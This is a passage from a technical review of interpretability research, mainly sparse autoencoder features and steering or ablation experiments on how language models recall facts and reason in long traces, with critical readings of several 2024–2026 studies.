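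Another reason is that the sample may be too small, since restarts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7.4% to 5.5% at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 2,600 independent responses per condition. With 240, as in the test on new prompts, the chance is only about 13%, so a null result would have been almost no evidence against an effect. An experiment needs fewer responses when restarts are more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% of responses. At that rate, about 500 responses per condition would be enough to detect the same relative reduction.

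If the measure is sensitive and the sample large enough, the main remaining explanation for a weak effect is compensation, meaning that other components take over. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) removed groups of heads with different roles in deduction. On a broad knowledge test, removing one group affected two of the models about as little as removing random heads. Removing all three groups reduced reasoning accuracy on synthetic problems to nearly zero. The paper's explanation for the weaker result is that heads in the remaining groups took over. The two results come from different tasks, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but researchers who tested the groups only one at a time could have dismissed them all.

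Gong and colleagues offer a systematic way to find backup components. They remove the component under test, measure the effect of ablating each of the others, and subtract the effect of the same ablation in the intact model. The components whose effects grow most are the likely backups. In GPT-2, this ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The same method could show whether other features become more important for restarting once the 26 features are removed.

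Such a search may also find nothing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for telling living things from objects in four models, then used the method that had found it to look for a replacement. It found almost none, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components. If a null result survives these tests, a researcher can say that the model does not need the feature for this behaviour on these prompts, but the feature may still take part in the behaviour whenever it is present.

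## Interventions on the recall of facts

Recalled facts are common in reasoning traces, but few interventions target them. Recall is hard to study partly because the word has at least three meanings, and each needs a different measure. A model may retrieve a fact it learned in training, return to something earlier in the text, or write "I remember" without retrieving anything relevant. One of Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder features caused the third behavior.

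| Meaning of recall | Example | Measure that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a learned fact | Naming a film's director when the text does not | Lead of the true answer over a false one |
| Returning to earlier text | Repeating a number from the question | Whether the output changes when the earlier text does |
| Recall wording | "I remember" before something unrelated | Frequency of such phrases, and whether the statement that follows is right |

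*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) defines the lead as the score of the true answer minus the score of a false one. For example, after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the lead is the score of "Virginia" minus the score of "Milan". A feature that only adds recall phrases should not change the lead.

Some work on "recall" is about retrieving earlier text, such as the "recall" waits of Hwang and colleagues and the item-finding attention heads in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. Ablating those heads changes recall inside a reasoning trace, but the items come from the prompt, so the ablation doesn't test recall of knowledge from training.

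A model can answer correctly without having retrieved the fact directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a model that infers which club hosted early Oasis concerts from the facts that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous club there. The paper therefore checks separately whether a model has stored a fact, and argues that reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts that they cannot produce when asked directly.

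### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that signal whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. At the last token of each name, they calculated

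separation score = share of known names where the feature is active − share of unknown names where it is active.

The known-entity feature is the one that scores well on all four types of name, and the unknown-entity feature is the one that scores well on all four when the sign of the score is reversed. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

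Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown names, using edits with about twice the norm of the activation. For comparison, they also steered along ten random features. The unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. The known-entity feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, where the known-entity feature did not make the model decline less often.

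These results show that the features affect whether the model answers, but they provide little evidence about retrieval. The model had gotten every tested fact about these names wrong, so there were few, if any, correct answers for steering to elicit.

Attention provides more direct evidence about retrieval. Some attention heads in later layers move facts from a name to the end of the question. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. Adding the unknown-entity feature made later heads attend less to the name, and adding the known-entity feature made them attend more. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it reduced attention significantly more than only one of the ten, although the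 second-best unknown-entity feature did so for nine. The feature may therefore make retrieval harder, but the attention test did not measure whether the model failed to recall the fact.

### Whether the right fact appears

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features in the 2-billion-parameter chat model at strengths that occur in ordinary text. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, which raised the model's refusal rate from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. That method would have given a rate of 92% for the same steered responses, so some responses that sounded like refusals still contained an answer or fell into another category.

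Che and Li then edited only the last token of the name. Raising the unknown-entity feature to 15.5, a high but natural value, increased the rate of declining to answer by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Raising it to 117.8, nearly four times its highest natural value, increased the rate by 12 points. The original edit was about as large as this second one but was applied to every token from the name to the end of the prompt, and it increased the rate by 46 points. Most of the original effect therefore seems to come from repeating the edit across tokens.

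Che and Li's clearest test of retrieval uses entities with both a common and a rare name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also known as BFP4F. Across 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. The known-entity feature is also stronger on common names, so it might have caused this improvement. To test this, Che and Li copied the feature's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question, and accuracy changed by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). Copying the whole activation at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points.

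The activation at the name therefore contains something that helps the model produce the fact, but the known-entity feature accounts for little or none of this effect. The rest could come from stored knowledge of the game or from a clue in its name. *Battlefield Play4Free* names the game's series, so a model could guess the genre without having stored it, and copying the whole activation would also transfer that clue. Testing pairs in which neither name hints at the answer would distinguish these explanations.

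Familiarity may still influence whether a model answers, through more than one SAE feature. Che and Li also built difference-of-means directions from known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known ones reproduced 89% of the normal difference in declining. In Gemma, the direction reproduced 27%, and the unknown-entity feature alone reproduced 12%, which was not reliably different from zero.

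The commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar features. It seems to decline by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress the features that make it decline. When asked which sport the unfamiliar Michael Batkin plays, it normally apologises. Strengthening the known-answer features makes it name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess, so these features allow an answer without supplying the correct one. These interventions also had to raise the features well above their ordinary values, and strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

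### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general switch between working out an answer and remembering it. They studied four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus their instruction-tuned versions. In each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean last-token activations for reasoning questions and for memory questions. For the causal test, they added a multiple of this direction at every token of the question in the base models, with a positive sign for reasoning questions and a negative sign for memory questions. They chose the strength using separate validation questions.

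| Test | Steered toward | Gain in accuracy across the four models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory questions | Memory | 5.6 to 12.6 |
| PopQA | Memory | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| C-Eval, humanities | Memory | 0 to 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | Reasoning | 0.9 to 15.5 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 0.8 to 4.1 |
| MGSM (GSM8K in other languages) | Reasoning | 0 to 6.1 |

Of these, PopQA comes closest to testing factual retrieval because it asks open questions about single facts, and its gains are among the smallest. It also counts a reply as correct if any part matches an accepted answer, so steering could raise the score by making the model list more candidates. Gains are much larger on MMLU-Pro, which uses multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Base models don't always answer these in the expected form, and Hong and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens, so a change in answering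 style could account for some of the gain.

Hong and colleagues describe no random-direction control. This matters because they tuned the steering strength, and tests by Hsu and colleagues showed that tuning can make even random directions look effective. However, the effect depended on which way they steered. Accuracy on the MMLU-Pro memory questions rose as they steered further toward memory, while accuracy on GSM8K rose as they steered toward reasoning, and a general disturbance would not easily produce both results.

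Hong and colleagues also tested 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the direction. Steering the activations to the expected side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy started at 0% and could not fall. Choosing at random among the nine other options would correct about 11% of the answers.

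What the direction represents is also uncertain. Its strength correlates with GPT-4o's scores for how much reasoning a question needs (0.84 and 0.75 in two models). But GPT-4o scored the questions from 0 to 1 under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, so a direction that only detected numbers would also correlate with the scores.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) examined such surface differences in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Between competition mathematics and PopQA, ranking prompts by length alone placed a reasoning question above a factual one 99.4% of the time. Matching the lengths and adding two more datasets lowered this to 66%, but a classifier using only vocabulary still reached 99.1%. A single direction in the model's activations reached 100%, barely better than vocabulary alone.

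Nabi then recomputed the direction in a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The new direction separated the questions just as well, but its average cosine similarity with the original was only 0.45. Steering a reasoning model with a direction from its base model may therefore miss much of the distinction. Nabi did not steer either model, so the effect on recall remains untested.

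Ablation offers somewhat better evidence that recall and reasoning rely on partly different components. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), disabling components linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling components linked to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Random ablations of equal size lowered performance by about 2%. General damage is an unlikely explanation because each ablation mainly affected one task. The result does not show whether the recall components store the facts or help other parts of the model find them.

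### Can a direction carry a fact?

The known-entity feature and the reasoning–memory direction cannot encode particular facts by themselves. Each is one direction used for every question, and its strength is a single number. That number can represent how familiar a name is, but it can hardly specify which of thousands of film directors made a given film. At most, these features could control retrieval, influence whether the model answers, or change the style of the answer.

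Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tried storing each fact in its own vector. The experiments used two Qwen3.5 models and facts about the user, such as "My dog's name is Pepper." The method records how this sentence changes the activations in three late layers and stores the average change as the vector. In a later conversation without the sentence, it adds the vector wherever the topic matches.

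The models used the fact correctly and coherently in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the prompt stated the fact. At twice the vectors' normal strength, more than 80% of replies were loops. Asked for the dog's name, the model wrote "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vectors also never improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the facts, so they had stored a word the model could write but not reason with.

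Jumle suggests that this happens because attention normally computes what a fact implies for each new question, while a stored average stays the same. The design also contributes, because it applies the edit at many tokens and only near the end of the model. Che and Li copied a whole activation at one token, around the middle of the network, and accuracy rose by more than ten points. Editing at the name therefore seems more promising for recall than constantly pushing toward the answer, although Jumle's facts came from a conversation and Che and Li's came from training.

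### Recall inside long reasoning traces

Very few experiments alter how models retrieve learned facts inside long reasoning traces. Venhoff and colleagues steered traces with their direction for adding knowledge, but they measured how much of the text was labeled as adding knowledge, not whether the added facts were correct. The closest experiments from 2026 either ablate attention heads that find items in the prompt or change the written text.

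*Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses the text-based approach with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled in its traces, removed those that only restated the question, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched on or off. In both cases the model answered considerably better than with dummy text. A feature that makes a model write down related facts could therefore improve its answers just by putting those facts in the text, without making any single fact easier to retrieve. Some mentions of the answer remained in the lists, so part of the gain may come from copying.

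A direct test would use questions whose answers the model has stored but gives in only some runs, so that the intervention could raise or lower accuracy. The experimenter would cut each trace just before the fact first appears and change the feature at that token within its natural range. Comparing the probability of the fact with that of a plausible false answer would then help distinguish the feature's possible roles.

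| Role of the feature | Setting it to zero | Copying its value from another question the model can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the fact | The right answer loses its lead | The other question's answer becomes more likely |
| Controls retrieval | The right answer loses its lead | The right answer keeps its lead |
| Sets the style | The right answer keeps its lead, but "I remember" becomes rarer | The right answer keeps its lead |

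The trace should end with words such as "The director is", so that the model cannot decline. If the right answer keeps its lead over wrong ones with those words, but the model declines more often without them, the feature affects the decision to answer rather than retrieval. Separate runs without the forced words would show how often the model writes "I remember" and whether a correct fact follows. Random features with similar activity would serve as the baseline. Venhoff and colleagues' direction would be a good first candidate, since it already makes open reasoning models write more sentences that look like recall.

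## The dispute over whether "reasoning features" track reasoning

Some researchers have searched SAEs for features that represent reasoning itself, or one kind of reasoning such as backtracking. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes that every basic reasoning behaviour has its own direction, and calls each vector in an SAE's decoder a "reasoning vector". Two other groups report that strengthening selected features changes how models reason and improves their answers. Ma and colleagues tested more than a thousand candidate features and found none that tracked reasoning independently of its usual wording.

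### Features active around reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill Llama model. They first looked for words that R1 uses much more often in its traces than ordinary written solutions to the same problems do. After removing words that are common in books, they kept ten that signal uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then gave each feature a score:

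ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere).

The first share is the feature's share of the SAE's total activity near the ten words, from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. The second is its share of the activity at all other tokens. H lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words, so a feature that responds only to "wait" gets a lower score. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

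They steered the model with each of the 46 features by adding the feature's vector at twice its maximum recorded strength. On MATH-500, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 lowered it by at most two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then ran a larger test on the nine best features and on feature 3942, which had shortened the traces. In this test, the model's answer to each problem was the majority vote of four attempts. The table gives accuracy for four of these features, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens.

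| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

In their abstract, Galichin and colleagues report a 2.2% performance gain and 20.5% longer traces. Both figures come from MATH-500, but from different features. Feature 4395 improved performance by 2.2 points with traces only about 5% longer, while feature 16778 made traces 20.5% longer and improved performance by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the largest gain on AIME but shortened traces on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning does not explain the gains well.

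MATH-500 is also a weak test of these features because the researchers had already used it to choose nine of them. If 46 features had no effect and random variation gave each change in accuracy a standard deviation of one point, about 14 would still gain half a point or more, and the best would gain about two points. The other two benchmarks are fairer tests, and six features improved accuracy on both, by one to four of the 30 AIME problems and two to eight of the 198 GPQA questions. That is encouraging, but all six comparisons share one unsteered baseline, so if it scored low by chance, every feature would look useful. Galichin and colleagues also don't describe steering with random features. This matters especially for the longer traces, because all four features in Troitskii and colleagues' mathematics test also lengthened the traces, whatever their labels.

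To find out where the 46 features come from, Galichin and colleagues retrained the SAE in stages and looked for features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the originals. An SAE for the base model contained no matches, and further training on reasoning text produced matches for only 4% of the 46. After the SAE was also trained on the reasoning model's activations on such text, 51% or 60% had a match, depending on the order of the stages. Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of the features emerge only with reasoning training. But the procedure missed at least 40% of the features that the reasoning model certainly has, so it could also miss features of the base model. Ward and colleagues found their backtracking direction, which does not decode to "wait", in the base model's activations.

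### Features chosen by what they promote

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead chose features by their effect on the output. They trained SAEs on the last layer of the same R1-Distill model and of Qwen3-8B, and looked for features that control five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and trying out a hypothesis.

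The researchers searched for features in two stages. They first used the logit lens to find the tokens that each feature's decoder vector promotes, and kept a feature if at least two of its ten most promoted tokens were keywords for the strategy. This stage took a single matrix multiplication and removed over 99% of the features. In the second stage, they steered 50 partial traces with each remaining feature, and GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. They kept the feature with the highest success rate for each strategy.

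They then tested the chosen features on 200 traces from recent AIME problems and 200 from GPQA, with three language models voting as judges. The table shows success rates averaged over both models and both benchmarks.

| Method | Backtracking | Verifying by another method | All five strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of keywords | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| Inserting a written instruction | 21% | 21% | 47% |
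| Steering with a difference of means | 66% | 52% | 67% |
| Steering with the SAE feature | 77% | 80% | 81% |

The SAE features controlled verification much better than averaged directions did. For backtracking, the advantage was one or two points in two of the four model-benchmark combinations and about 20 points in the other two. Part of the advantage may come from the search, which picked the best of dozens of SAE features for each strategy, while averaging labelled passages gives only one direction. In a preliminary test, Fang and colleagues also subtracted the features, which made the strategies 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter.

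Fang and colleagues argue that the features do more than promote keywords, because raising the keywords' scores worked much less well. In one example, that method made the model write "another" but carry on testing values as before, while the SAE feature made it propose a different approach. The difference in behaviour is real, but the explanation is doubtful because the main experiments steer at the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores. Apart from the rescaling, the edit adds the same pattern to the scores every time, and no attention head receives it as input. It can therefore affect later text only through the words the model writes. The feature probably works better because it shifts the scores of the entire vocabulary, including words that fit a new approach, rather than just a few keywords.

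Features from other layers could do more. In Qwen3-8B, steering worked about equally well at all the layers tested beyond layer 20. An edit at the earlier of these layers can change later computation directly. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered one made to start with the same words would show whether this happens.

The same study offers the most direct comparison of the two ways of choosing features. Fang and colleagues used ReasonScore to pick the same number of features as in their first stage, then steered with all of them. In the R1-Distill model, 61% of the features chosen by promoted tokens controlled a strategy, compared with 33% of those chosen by ReasonScore. In Qwen3-8B, the shares were 52% and 27%. A feature's activity around reasoning words is therefore a poor guide to what it does when strengthened, at least at the last layer, where decoder vectors act on tokens most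 directly.

Steering also helped the models correct mistakes. Fang and colleagues took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, appended "wait", and steered toward a strategy that a separately trained model had chosen for the problem. With "wait" alone, the models corrected between 1% and 21% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and benchmark. With SAE steering, they corrected between 6% and 33%, an average gain of seven points. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it cannot show how many right answers the same steering would overturn.

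### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to suspect that SAE features pick out telltale words. They describe an activation during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that most traces share, such as the word "wait". The random vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as phrasing and how the model divides the problem into steps. It spreads evenly over n other directions.

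An SAE with a sparsity penalty λ minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total strength of the features. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, the best solution reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. The cue loses little because all of it lies in one feature. The varied part has only about b/√n in each direction, so most of it falls below the threshold. The theorem states that the share of its squared length that survives is, on average,

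at most √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b).

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. With 100 directions, u is 2 and at most 5.4% of the varied part survives. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% survives. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token.

They present this as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train. The theorem shows that sparsity preserves whatever is common to many traces, and the conclusion depends on their assumption that this common element is a word. If a language model also had one steady signal for "reconsider the last step", sparsity would preserve that signal just as well. Experiments are needed to determine whether SAE features are cues or signals of this kind.

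### A few tokens in ordinary text

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It does not activate on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". It also stays active when someone rewords the reasoning but keeps its logic.

To find candidates, they compared 1,000 passages from reasoning traces with 1,000 from ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long. For every feature they took the highest strength in each passage and calculated

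d = (average on reasoning − average on web text) / pooled standard deviation.

They kept the 100 features with the largest d. The main experiments cover two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Combining these models with two collections of reasoning text and several layers gave 14 configurations. Eight more in the appendix use other models or other ways of ranking the features.

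This comparison is better at finding features for the general style of reasoning text than for backtracking or checking. A perfect backtracking feature would have a strength of 1 in every passage with backtracking and 0 in all others. If 5% of the reasoning passages contained backtracking, its d would be √(2 × 0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.32. The top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so it would probably not have made the list.

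Ma and colleagues then took the tokens that most activated each candidate and inserted a few into web text, usually three in a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting them at the beginning or scattering them, and counted only the strongest effect for each candidate. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates became measurably more active. The range across all 22 configurations was 43% to 96%.

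These percentages include weak effects, from d = 0.2 upward. Of the 1,400 candidates in the main configurations, 44% responded strongly (d of at least 0.8), 30% responded weakly or moderately, and 26% did not respond. In one configuration of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the tokens closed 94% of the gap in average strength between web text and reasoning. The median was only 36%, so a few very active features account for much of the 94%. The paper also doesn't describe a comparison with three random tokens, which would show how much any odd insertion disturbs a feature.

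Even so, the test makes it hard to defend a label such as "reasoning" for the features that responded strongly, if the only evidence is that they are more active on reasoning text. The test is weaker evidence against a link with a particular behaviour. A change of course often follows the word "wait", so a feature that prepares the model for such a change could respond to the word wherever it occurs.

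### Counterexamples written by an AI model

The remaining 364 candidates had not responded to the inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of them, at most 20 per configuration. For each feature, Gemini read the passages where the feature was most active and proposed what it might detect. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. A non-reasoning text counted if the feature reached at least half its maximum strength on the reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each that counted, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

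Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. One feature in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was active on plans for solving problems and on a description of someone stocking a break room with coffee. Both used words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature was inactive on a paraphrase of a subtraction problem that began "Solving the sticker problem requires basic arithmetic."

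The counterexamples rule out the claim that these features respond to every form of reasoning and to nothing else, but they leave more room for narrower descriptions. Another feature responded to a text about packing china, in which the writer needs to wrap the plates separately and will first cushion the cups with paper. A feature for planning might well respond to this text, since it describes a plan with steps. The paraphrases can also remove the behaviour along with the wording. In the original sticker problem, the writer is deciding which operation to use. The paraphrase reports that decision from outside, so a feature for choosing the next step would plausibly switch off.

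Ma and colleagues call their definition intentionally strict. A few counterexamples are enough to reject a feature, even one that is right nine times out of ten. The paper does not test the procedure on a feature with an accepted meaning. If a well-established feature for a city or a language also failed, the result would be stronger evidence about the test than about reasoning. Researchers could check this by running the same ten rounds on such features.

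Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrasting activity on reasoning text and web text. They show that a large difference in activity is not enough to call a feature a reasoning feature. They leave open the possibility that some features mix a cue with part of the reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features or represents it as something other than a direction.

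### A steering test with large effects

Ma and colleagues also steered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with the three features that had the largest d in one configuration. They used the same formula as Galichin and colleagues, again at twice the maximum strength.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

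Their abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which fits only feature 578. Steering feature 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by 24 points (48 of 198 questions), far more than chance could explain. Later in the paper, they write more accurately that steering produced either minimal changes or lower accuracy.

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored lower than that when steered with features 1053 and 0, probably because many responses ended without a valid answer. This would happen if the text looped until it reached the 16,384-token limit. In that case, the features mainly stopped the model from finishing rather than making it reason badly, and steering with a random feature at similar strength might have done the same. The experiment did not test random features or weaker steering, and did not count behaviours such as backtracking. It therefore provides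 no evidence that the features are inert, and very little evidence about what they do.

Ma and colleagues' steering result also does not contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues found. Galichin's team steered a reasoning model with features selected partly for their effect on accuracy, whereas Ma's team steered an ordinary instruction-tuned model with features selected only for their activity.

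### What activates a feature and what it changes

Ma and colleagues' three criteria all concern the text that activates a feature, whereas the claim that a feature drives backtracking concerns what happens when someone alters the feature. A feature can therefore fail all three criteria and still drive backtracking. For example, it might activate only on the word "wait", in recipes as well as in proofs, and still push later layers toward rereading the problem. A feature could also track the logic of an argument through every paraphrase without later layers using it.

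Ma and colleagues accept that steering a feature for "wait" can make a model backtrack more, and they write that their results do not make such features less useful for interventions. They dispute the inference from "steering with this feature changes the reasoning" to "this feature represents the reasoning". Galichin and colleagues make that inference when they describe their features as responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms. Their steering results support the weaker claim that adding some of these vectors changes trace length and perhaps accuracy. Fang and colleagues have better evidence about specific strategies because they had judges look at what the model did next, but they did not test whether the features activate when the model uses those strategies unprompted.

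Hoang and colleagues treat whether a feature has the same effect in every context as a third, separate property. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as a country, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. To find the second kind, they looked for features active on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever words the examples contained. Removing these features together lowered accuracy on all four tasks with all three types of SAE, each time by more than removing random features of similar activity did on average. In the most extreme case, accuracy on a rule-following task fell from 100% to 17.9%, while removing the random sets left it at 92.1%.

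Yet of the 239 features they selected this way, only three pushed next-token scores in one consistent direction. Three more had effects that varied within a few directions. Another 74 had scattered effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because a feature that helps copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Even among about 10,600 features for facts about countries, only 25 had consistent effects.

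A feature that helps carry out a check may well behave the same way, since the right continuation depends on the calculation. Fang and colleagues' first stage requires a feature to promote the same keywords everywhere, so it can find features that start a check but would probably miss those that compare the two results. The features that Hoang and colleagues found also mattered as sets, which is consistent with no single feature representing a piece of reasoning, a possibility that Ma and colleagues leave open. However, Hoang and colleagues studied a 2-billion-parameter model that gave one-token answers, and they left longer reasoning to future work.

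Nobody in this dispute has run both kinds of test on the same features. Starting would be easy because Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained for the R1-Distill model. Researchers could insert tokens for the 46 hand-picked features, ask Gemini for counterexamples, and then steer with the same features at strengths that occur naturally, counting backtracks and checks as well as right answers. Since the 46 features scored highly for being active around ten words, many would probably respond to the inserted tokens. It is not known whether the features that respond would also change behaviour less than the others. The tests could also extend to the full R1, a much larger model for which Goodfire has released SAEs.

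### SAEs trained on whole steps

An SAE that processes one token at a time may be poorly suited to finding behaviour that spans a sentence or more. To build their hybrid models, Venhoff and colleagues trained very small SAEs on activations averaged over each sentence. They limited these SAEs to between 5 and 50 features to leave little room for incidental differences in language. This makes it harder for a feature to represent a single phrase, though sentences in the same category can still share wording.

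Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, built an SAE that works on whole reasoning steps. A small language model takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses them into a sparse list of features. A second model then reconstructs the current step from the problem, the earlier steps and the features. Because the second model already has the earlier text, the features only need to record what the new step adds. They built one version from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and another from a Llama model with one billion.

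They then trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its features. The table gives the accuracy for two of these properties, whether the step is correct and whether it follows logically from what came before. The first row shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Features | Correct (GSM8K) | Correct (MATH-500) | Logical (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
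| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

Step-level features were clearly better for logic and for correctness on grade-school problems, but not for correctness on the harder problems. Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment does not support the claim that they know this beforehand, because the encoder has already read the finished step when it produces the features.

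Yang and colleagues also altered the features. In one example, changing the features that two solutions shared mostly affected the wording. In another, swapping the features that differed between two solutions swapped the order of operations. These results separate wording from reasoning, as Ma and colleagues ask, but each comes from a single example, and nobody has applied Ma and colleagues' paraphrase test to these features.

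The features also belong to a separate pair of models that Yang and colleagues trained to compress and rewrite steps. Changing a feature shows what the second of these models then writes, but not what the original Qwen or Llama model would have done. Testing the original model would require finding activations in it that match a step-level feature, altering them, and checking whether the next step changes in the same way.

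## What a successful intervention shows about the model's own computation

If researchers edit a feature and the next step of the trace changes as they predicted, the result is consistent with several claims about the model, some much stronger than others. The table lists six, starting with the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the output | Runs with and without the edit differ on the same text |
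| The effect is specific to this direction | Other edits of equal length or disruption do much less |
| The feature is sufficient | Adding it produces the behaviour where the model would otherwise carry on |
| The feature is necessary | Removing it prevents the behaviour, and matched removals do not |
| The model uses the feature at natural strength | Changing it within its ordinary range changes the behaviour |
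| Later computation treats the edited value as what it stands for | The same edit has different, predictable consequences when the next operation changes |

The claims further down are more informative about the model's own computation, but evidence for one does not establish the others. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied SAE features that respond to particular names in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating a feature lowered the lead of the name it responds to by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73 for the right name. But with fifteen such features removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. The features had a specific effect but were not necessary, at least while other parts of the model could compensate.

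A feature can also be sufficient to steer a network even when ablating it has no effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such cases in a small artificial network with known features. The network sometimes stores two features as opposite ends of one direction, and an SAE feature pointing along that direction has a positive strength at only one end. At the other end its strength is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing, but subtracting its vector still steers the network. The null result comes from how the SAE reads the activation. The network does use the direction, and projecting it out would remove both features.

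### Editing a value that the model computes from

Testing the last claim in the table requires a task in which every edit has a known consequence. For example, a model might keep a running total of 5 and have to add 2 next. Changing the stored total to 6 should make it write 8. If the model has to double the total instead, the same edit should make it write 12. An edit that only raises the probability of the token "8" would produce 8 both times.

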